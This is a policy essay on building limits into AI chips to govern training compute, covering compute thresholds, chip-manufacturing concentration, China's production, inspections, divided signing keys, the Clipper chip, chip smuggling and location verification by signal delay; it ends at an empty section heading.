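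Some of the most capable models were trained with less compute than the best-known threshold, 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level per training run would have permitted them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

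Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if used alone. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. Legislators can then lower a legal threshold again, which is impossible for one built into a fixed circuit.

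Progress may also be speeding up. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR measured overall capabilities and did not isolate algorithms, but if the rate of algorithmic progress alone doubled, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and a fixed cap would loosen tenfold in about eight months. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

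### Abilities that a training cap does not count

Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, model-generated text, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

Kaplan's figures illustrate the effect. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can explain such a difference. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the index than GPT-4.5, 149 to 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

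A meter on the chip would count operations in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a hardware cap need not have the gap left by a law that counts only pretraining. Distillation is harder to account for, because a developer who trains on the answers of another company's model benefits from the computation that went into that model, but the developer's own chips never perform it. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists similar loopholes, such as enlarging a model that is already trained or letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

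### What a weakening cap can still do

A cap can slow the leading developers without stopping them. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year. Under such a cap, progress would have continued at a little over half its usual speed. By their conversion, the length of the tasks that models can complete would have grown about threefold a year instead of 7.6-fold.

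A single cut in compute delays a developer less than one might expect, because each further step in capability multiplies the computation needed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about American laboratories giving up much of their compute. Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, cutting a developer's training compute to a tenth lowers the capability score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. At 0.55 units of progress a year, that is a delay of about eight months, or less if progress has since accelerated.

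ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese developers depend partly on following American ones. They can adopt methods that others have already tested and train on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk estimates they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow. A cap that slowed only the leaders would therefore slow some of their followers too, although the gap would probably narrow.

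These estimates assume that algorithms improve just as fast under a cap. Developers need computation to test new methods, but some important methods needed little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the computation used to develop methods in two prominent open models. FlashAttention, which reduces the time chips spend moving data, took about 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations to develop, which one H100 could perform in 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation. ZeRO, which divides the memory needs of training between chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per run would not have prevented either method, but a very strict limit on cluster size might have delayed ZeRO.

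Limits on chips can also restrict how many copies of a finished model run at once. This matters if the danger comes from the amount of work AI does, such as millions of hours of automated research, and not just from how capable a single copy is. Such limits could also slow the discovery of better algorithms as AI takes over more of that research. If every chip in a data centre ran at a fifth of its normal speed, the models running there would do about a fifth of the work. Slowing chips that serve only a few users each would require a cap on memory bandwidth.

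Algorithmic progress weakens this effect too, because Scher and Thiergart note that more efficient methods reduce the computation needed to run models as well as to train them. If the computation needed for inference fell sixfold a year, an owner of H20s would make up for their 6.7-fold disadvantage in arithmetic in about 13 months. An owner of the same number of H100s could use the same methods and would still be 6.7 times ahead. A fixed cap on speed can therefore preserve a gap between two groups of chip owners for much longer than it can keep either group below a particular level of ability.

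## Getting every manufacturer to build the limits in

A manufacturer that builds limits into its chips gives buyers a reason to choose a competitor that does not. If a government requires limits, its chip companies may lose sales and its AI developers may fall behind foreign rivals with unrestricted chips. Each company or country might accept limits if all the others did, but could put itself at a disadvantage by adopting them first.

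How many manufacturers have to take part depends on what the limits are for. The United States could require them on the chips it exports without anyone else's agreement. Two rival states could install guarantee processors only in the data centres where they train their most advanced models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls this a targeted deployment. Neither arrangement would restrict chips anywhere else. A worldwide ceiling on training runs would need every large manufacturer to take part, because a single one selling chips without the limits could supply everyone who wants to exceed the ceiling.

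The added cost of a limit would probably not drive many buyers away from Nvidia. Aarne and Petrie use 5 per cent of a chip's cost as an example, or 10 per cent if rival states each supply their own security parts. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes will cost about $20,000. The B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and a 10 per cent surcharge would reduce that only to 3.1 times. But the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so even a small surcharge could lead buyers to choose Huawei's chip for inference with few users. Buyers may care less about the price than about whether a foreign authority could stop their chips.

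### Few companies make AI chips

Nvidia's chips made up 65.5 per cent of the AI computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google had about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon about 5 per cent each, and Huawei about 3 per cent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025.

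The designers depend on even fewer suppliers. This table's entries for China follow Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

| Stage | Leading companies | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | No comparable machine likely until after 2030 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
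| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, about two generations behind |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (US) | Huawei, Cambricon and others |

Four American companies designed 97 per cent of the computing power in Voronoi's count, so a single US law could remove most of the competitive pressure to leave limits out. Nvidia would not lose sales to AMD by including a circuit that both companies had to include. Taiwan could reinforce the law by forbidding TSMC to make AI chips without limits, and South Korea could forbid its memory companies to supply memory for such chips.

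A rule requiring every manufacturer to build the limits in would work only if the factories knew who their customers were. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got round US controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. Under the rule, TSMC would have to check the design and the real buyer of every AI chip it made.

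### Chinese production

China is the main exception to this concentration. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

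Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of this year's chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before US controls took effect or obtained from smugglers. Half use a slower type of memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies supplied, it would reach only 11 per cent.

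Chinese chips are also harder to train on. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

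A small share of the world's chip production can be enough to break a global ceiling. At 40 per cent utilisation, Huawei's output for 2026 could support about 30 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek wants them for running its models, but if it could train on them at the same utilisation, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Huawei's weaker software would probably slow the run.

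Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, are increasing production too, although they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. An agreement that covered only Huawei would leave them free to sell chips without the limits.

### Will manufacturing stay concentrated long enough?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that secure chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. If development began in January 2027, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Manufacturing would need to stay concentrated until then for governments to reach every new chip through a few suppliers.

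Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy EUV machines, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. As Chinese memory production grows, the slower processors will replace memory as the main constraint. Huawei has moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, but it still lacks the memory to make the chip in large numbers.

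The forecast is much less certain beyond 2030. Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already uses the technique in a phone chip and intends to use it in an AI chip in 2030. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside US export controls. Large AI chips are far harder to stack than phone chips because they run hotter and are more likely to contain a defect. But if Huawei succeeded, withholding EUV machines would be a less effective control.

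In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so production would still be concentrated. But it is about as much computing power as the whole world had running at the end of 2025. American companies and their suppliers may keep their lead until the limits are widespread, while China makes enough chips without the limits for hundreds of very large training runs.

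### The chips already sold

Even if every manufacturer built limits into new chips, the old ones would remain in use. If the world's installed computing power grows g-fold a year and all the growth comes from limited chips, the share of old, unlimited chips after t years is:

share = g⁻ᵗ

The installed total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). More recently, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also reports that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the installed total would eventually grow at the same rate. The table includes a much slower rate for comparison.

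| Yearly growth (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |

At recent growth rates, CNAS's four years would be more than enough for limited chips to dominate. But growth may slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding at their present pace for long unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. The share of unlimited chips also cannot fall to zero while some manufacturers keep making them. If unlimited chips made up 4 per cent of all new computing power, their share of the total would settle at about 4 per cent.

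Older chips' total computing power does not shrink just because they make up a smaller share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. At 40 per cent utilisation, the running chips could support about 550 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Many owners use their chips for other work, but nothing in the hardware would stop a group of owners from using them for training.

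Delay makes this stock much larger. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 200 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, the earliest that CNAS estimates secure chips could be ready. Old chips eventually wear out or become expensive to run compared with more efficient new ones, but they last for several years, and better algorithms increase what they can do in the meantime. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that now needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need only about 800 two years later.

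Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can tolerate this. Like Heim and colleagues, they expect the developers with the most computing power to stay ahead, and they add that those developers can use their models to build defences against weaker models. But a better model does not guarantee a defence against, for example, a biological weapon.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of the old chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by random inspections. They hope owners could return some chips to have guarantee processors fitted. The census would be easiest in the United States. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is still about a million H100-equivalents, enough for about 35 of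 the runs described above.

Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips, which inspectors would have to find without a reliable list of buyers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### What neutral buyers and China would gain

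Easier export terms, such as the higher import allowance that Burga proposes for chips with certified limits, could persuade many neutral buyers to accept the limits. A data-centre company in a partly restricted country would have good reason to do so, because no other manufacturer could replace Nvidia in large volumes. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has explored selling in Malaysia and Egypt, but Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says the company does not plan to export AI chips on a large scale because it cannot meet Chinese demand. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that countries with urgent needs may still get small quantities.

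If Chinese production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei could have chips to spare by 2030. It could then advertise them as free of American limits. A country that now accepts a limited Nvidia chip for lack of an alternative might switch to Huawei.

China itself is harder to persuade with chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million exported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The United States could offer that many in return for limits. But Beijing has already held up large imports of H200s that had no new limits, and it is unlikely to be more willing to accept chips with an American limit built in.

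High-bandwidth memory or lithography machines would be a more attractive offer, because they would help Huawei make its own chips. But they would weaken the concentration of chipmaking that the agreement relies on. If China later withdrew, it would keep the machines and could use them to make chips without the limits. The United States has already cut off these supplies, so it cannot threaten to cut them off if China refuses to join.

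The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as Ansari notes. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. A similar bargain over chips could suit countries that cannot make their own. China can already make chips, so its position is closer to that of the nuclear powers in 1968, which the NPT allowed to keep their weapons.

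China might value restraint by the United States more than access to American chips. Aarne and Petrie describe several such deals that guarantee processors could support. Rival states could cap the size of their training runs, share their best models, or each hold a veto over some of the other's computing. They could also promise not to use AI to undermine each other's nuclear deterrents, though verifying that promise might require monitoring an entire country's research.

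A cap on each training run would still leave the United States with a large advantage. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With seven times as much computing power, American developers could run many more AI research assistants and improve their algorithms faster, even if every training run stayed below the cap. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem and suggest capping each state's total data-centre computing. That would require good tracking of chips rather than limits inside them. It would also be a much larger concession for the United States, which would have to stop building data centres while others caught up.

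A lagging state that lets the leader keep advancing in return for a promise about particular weapons may be far behind economically by the time somebody invents a weapon the promise does not cover. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may therefore insist on limits to the leader's overall progress while they still have bargaining power. The leader has an interest in avoiding such limits, unless it fears losing control of its own AI or being attacked by a rival that feels threatened.

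### Registering clusters instead of changing chips

A treaty that regulates clusters rather than chips needs less cooperation from manufacturers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), which Rahman proposed to amend, requires registration of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The rule applies equally to new Nvidia chips, old ones and Huawei's. A developer would have to split 29,000 H100s among more than 1,800 clusters to avoid registration.

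More owners would be affected with each generation of chips. An ordinary server with eight H100s is well below the threshold, but one with eight B200s is about as fast as 18 H100s and would have to be registered. Many universities and medium-sized companies would own clusters of that size. A neutral country would face paperwork and visits from inspectors, in return for some assurance that nobody else is training a dangerous model. A manufacturer would at least not lose sales to a rival with looser limits, because the same threshold would apply to both companies' chips.

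*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines registration with production quotas, which would restrict how many advanced chips each country could make or sell. Quotas would slow the growth in the stock of chips without built-in limits until secure chips were ready. They would also give manufacturers a reason to oppose the agreement, since Nvidia would have to give up sales and China would have to stop expanding an industry it regards as essential to its independence. Enforcing the quotas would require an accurate count of the chips leaving each factory.

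### Checking the factories

Each side would need to trust that the other's chips contained working limits. An American or Chinese security processor might have a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, or use two processors from rival groups of states and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Open designs such as OpenTitan, a security processor whose plans anyone can inspect, would also spare rival manufacturers from licensing Nvidia's technology.

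States could build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each state an incentive to make enclosures that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the processor itself, because its maker could hide a way to shut down the other side's chips.

They then propose a series of checks on production:

- Locks on the manufacturing equipment would prevent a factory from making a different security processor without an inspector's approval.
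- Cameras and resident inspectors from each group of states would watch the production line.
- Finished processors would go at random to independent laboratories for testing.
- Inspectors would take about one finished device in a thousand for closer tests and would compare images of some of the chips' circuits with the approved design.
- Customers would receive devices at random, so an attacker could not arrange to buy a particular altered batch.

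At that sampling rate, inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. They would almost certainly examine one from a batch of 29,000, but have only about a 10 per cent chance with a batch of 100. The checks therefore suit limits on large training runs better than rules against copying a finished model, because an attacker might break those rules with a single altered device.

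Sampling also covers only the devices that a factory presents as finished products. A government could tell a factory to make chips without the limits at night, or build a second, undeclared factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, and inspecting both at random. They admit that nothing in the hardware could stop a country with its own factories from making chips without limits. Other states could only detect this and respond.

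SMIC would be difficult to inspect. It makes phone chips as well as AI chips, so activity at the factory would not by itself reveal a violation. Inspectors could look for high-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips need and few companies make. But half of Huawei's AI chips this year use slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. Inspectors might also learn how SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV machines, and their governments could use that knowledge to tighten export controls. China would therefore have reason to refuse access even if it intended to comply.

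### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA shows that rival states can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Nuclear fuel and AI chips both come from a few complex facilities, and inspectors can compare what a facility makes with what it ships. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to help in both cases by looking for secret sites and recruiting informants. As an example of how useful intelligence can be, they cite the Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA later concluded that it was very likely an undeclared reactor, built even though Syria belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections.

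India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The treaty survived because those states did not supply nuclear weapons to other countries. A large chip manufacturer outside an agreement, by contrast, would have a commercial reason to sell to any buyer who wanted to avoid the limits.

Chips are also much more common than weapons-grade nuclear material and have far more legitimate uses. Companies buy them by the million, move them between countries and replace them every few years. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and handling it can leave particles that inspectors can find on surfaces long afterwards. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, unless it holds a trustworthy record of its use.

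*Toward a Global Regime* also draws on two other models. The Chemical Weapons Convention may fit the problem better, because its inspectors visit commercial factories that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, offers much less because it has no inspectors and China is not a member.

The most awkward difference from the nuclear case is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model every year, while the amount of nuclear material inspectors must look for stays the same. For plutonium, the IAEA uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb.

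## Who controls a chip after it is sold

Rival states could agree to build adjustable limits into every chip and still disagree about who may adjust them. Whoever can adjust the limits has power over computers that belong to other people, often in other countries. Critics fear that governments would use this power as leverage, that attackers would try to seize it, and that customers would buy other chips to avoid it. So far, the US government and Nvidia have moved only towards chips that report their approximate location, which is a much weaker measure.

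### What an authoriser could do to an owner

Suppose a university in Brazil buys 1,000 AI chips that need a new operating licence every week from an American agency. The agency could stop all the chips within about a week by refusing to renew their licences. It might do this because it had evidence that the university had let a sanctioned company use the chips, or to put pressure on Brazil in a trade dispute. Export controls, by contrast, affect only future deliveries. When the United States halted exports of the H20 for three months in 2025, the H20s already in China kept working. If those chips had needed weekly licences, a similar change of policy could have stopped them.

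The owner's own government could abuse the power too, for example by refusing licences to a newspaper that criticises it. One remedy is a law that lists the permitted grounds for refusing a licence, requires the authoriser to give reasons, and lets the owner appeal to a court. But the authoriser cannot use the limit to halt a dangerous training run quickly if the chips keep running during the appeal, and if they stop, the owner loses the use of them even when the refusal was a mistake. A foreign owner may also doubt that an American court would overrule the American government on a matter of national security.

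The damage an attacker could do with a stolen signing key depends on the chips' design. If chips run until they receive a signed order to stop, a thief could stop every chip that obeys the key. If chips run only while they have a licence, a thief could issue new licences but could not cancel the ones owners already hold. Licensing therefore protects honest owners better against a stolen key. But an attacker who knocked out the authoriser's computers for long enough would stop chips all over the world as their licences ran out.

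A licence check does not have to reveal anything about the chip owner's work. In Petrie's basic design, the chip sends out only random numbers and receives signatures in return. But an authoriser that wants to cap a training run also needs records of programs or data transfers, which could expose a company's research or its customers. Designers can prevent this by giving the chip no way to send such records, but then the authoriser cannot tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work.

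They can also keep the limit out of most chips. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its GPUs. People could be injured if the GPUs in these systems suddenly stopped. A rule covering only the fastest data-centre chips would probably spare most of these devices.

### Dividing the keys

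A threshold signature can split the power to sign licences among n parties. Each holds a share of the key, and any k of them can sign together without anyone ever having the whole key. An attacker has to steal k shares to forge a licence, but n − k + 1 parties can block every licence by refusing to sign.

| Rule | Parties needed to issue a licence | Parties needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
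| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A high threshold makes forgery harder but also makes it easier to stop chips. If all five parties have to agree, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing.

Two rival states cannot solve this problem between themselves. If either can sign alone, each can license its own chips without restraint, but if both must sign, each can block the other's chips. Adding a third party and requiring two of three signatures would break the deadlock, but both states would have to trust the third party, since it would decide every dispute.

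The parties could also set different thresholds for different decisions. Any two of five might renew an ordinary licence, while four of five would have to approve a larger training run. Stopping routine work would then take four refusals.

Dividing the key does not reassure an owner who suspects that the chip secretly accepts another key. Publishing the design of the licence check would let outsiders search it for hidden functions and ordinary mistakes. This need not help attackers much, because a good signature method stays secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. But owners cannot easily tell whether a chip matches the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford study, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against altered chips. It proposes combining several and having neutral bodies verify the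 results.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried divided keys and legal process in 1993, when it introduced the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. Investigators with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves.

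The government kept the encryption method secret, so most experts could not examine it. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, still found a flaw in how the chip gave investigators access. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, then encrypt calls without giving investigators access. Few people outside government bought the chip, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

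Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access creates weaknesses and undermines users' confidence. The chip's history is good evidence for the point about confidence, since few people bought it despite the divided keys and legal safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the security of operating licences. The Clipper scheme required the government to store keys that could decrypt private conversations, whereas an authoriser's key can only sign permissions. Still, the flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control while keeping the chip's benefits, and the owner of a licensed AI chip would look for a similar flaw.

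### The dispute over the H20

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip. It demanded documents about what it said was a backdoor, or hidden means of access, that could serve as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that an American bill on tracking chips had added to Chinese concerns.

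Nvidia denied the accusation. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, repeated the denial in a post in early August. Reber also rejected the idea in principle, writing that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the customer installs and controls, such as tools for monitoring performance.

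Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, because it wanted to sell the H20 in China. Its best argument is that one flaw in a standard off-switch could affect millions of chips. Its argument against secret backdoors is weaker against operating licences, which buyers would know about in advance. Nvidia had itself sold chips with restrictions that owners were not supposed to lift, including the limiter on cryptocurrency mining and the H20's reduced speed, but neither restriction allowed a government to stop a chip after delivery.

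A Chinese buyer could believe Nvidia's denial and still worry about future firmware updates. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips accept, so the US government could order the company to write an update that disables them. The update would take effect only if owners installed it, but they might need it to fix a security flaw.

Such worries could cost American companies sales. Transformer describes the fear that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, although Huawei cannot yet meet even Chinese demand. Burga points out that export restrictions also drive customers away. By 2025 the United States had restricted AI chip exports in some form to all but 18 countries, partly because smugglers could route chips through almost any of them. If chips with built-in safeguards allowed the government to relax those restrictions, some buyers might prefer those chips. Importing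 countries' governments may also want more oversight. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to the Malaysian news report *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

### How chips reach China

American lawmakers want to know where chips are because smugglers keep getting them past export controls. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research group, described the usual method to Transformer. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

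Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, though smugglers probably charge more. Even if they were all H100s, 25,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four months at 40 per cent utilisation. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes Senator Mike Rounds's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

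American prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases. They charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Smuggling has continued. In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced active routes through universities and South-East Asian ports. In November, the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips that Bloomberg had found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia.

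Charges do not prove guilt, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total. But the court cases and investigations are consistent with the gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Nvidia's position has shifted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 the company called the known amount insignificant, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Two months later, Huang stopped calling smuggling fake news when Congress questioned him, according to John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* reports Moolenaar's account.

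### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can use this to set an upper limit on how far away a chip is:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it and sends the answer back.
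3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.

If v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip, the greatest possible distance is:

d = v × t / 2

A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. In that time, a signal through fibre can travel at most about 1,000 kilometres and back, and the round trip to Hong Kong would take at least 25 milliseconds. Radio signals are faster, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner who built a chain of radio links could extend the range to 1,500 kilometres, which is still too short to reach Hong Kong.

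The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive early. A slow answer proves little about where the chip is, because the delay could come from distance, the owner or a congested network. Detours in the cables and the time the chip needs to calculate the signature also add delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum possible distance between the chip and the landmark. If a chip is 400 kilometres away, light needs 4 milliseconds for the round trip. If other delays add 6 milliseconds, the response time shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

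This is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to locate a building. It is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

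The low precision helps protect privacy. Burga told AI Frontiers that the method would reveal nothing about what a customer does with the chip, or even exactly where it is. GPS would give a more exact position, but its satellite signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. If the computer forwarded each question to the chip, the extra distance would lengthen the delay. To answer quickly enough, it would need the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised individual chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. More simply, a smuggler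 could keep a chip in Malaysia for one check and then move it, so the checks have to continue.

The method appears to be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the upper figure is about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so existing data centres might provide many of the landmarks. Google also tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to Reuters.

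### The Chip Security Act

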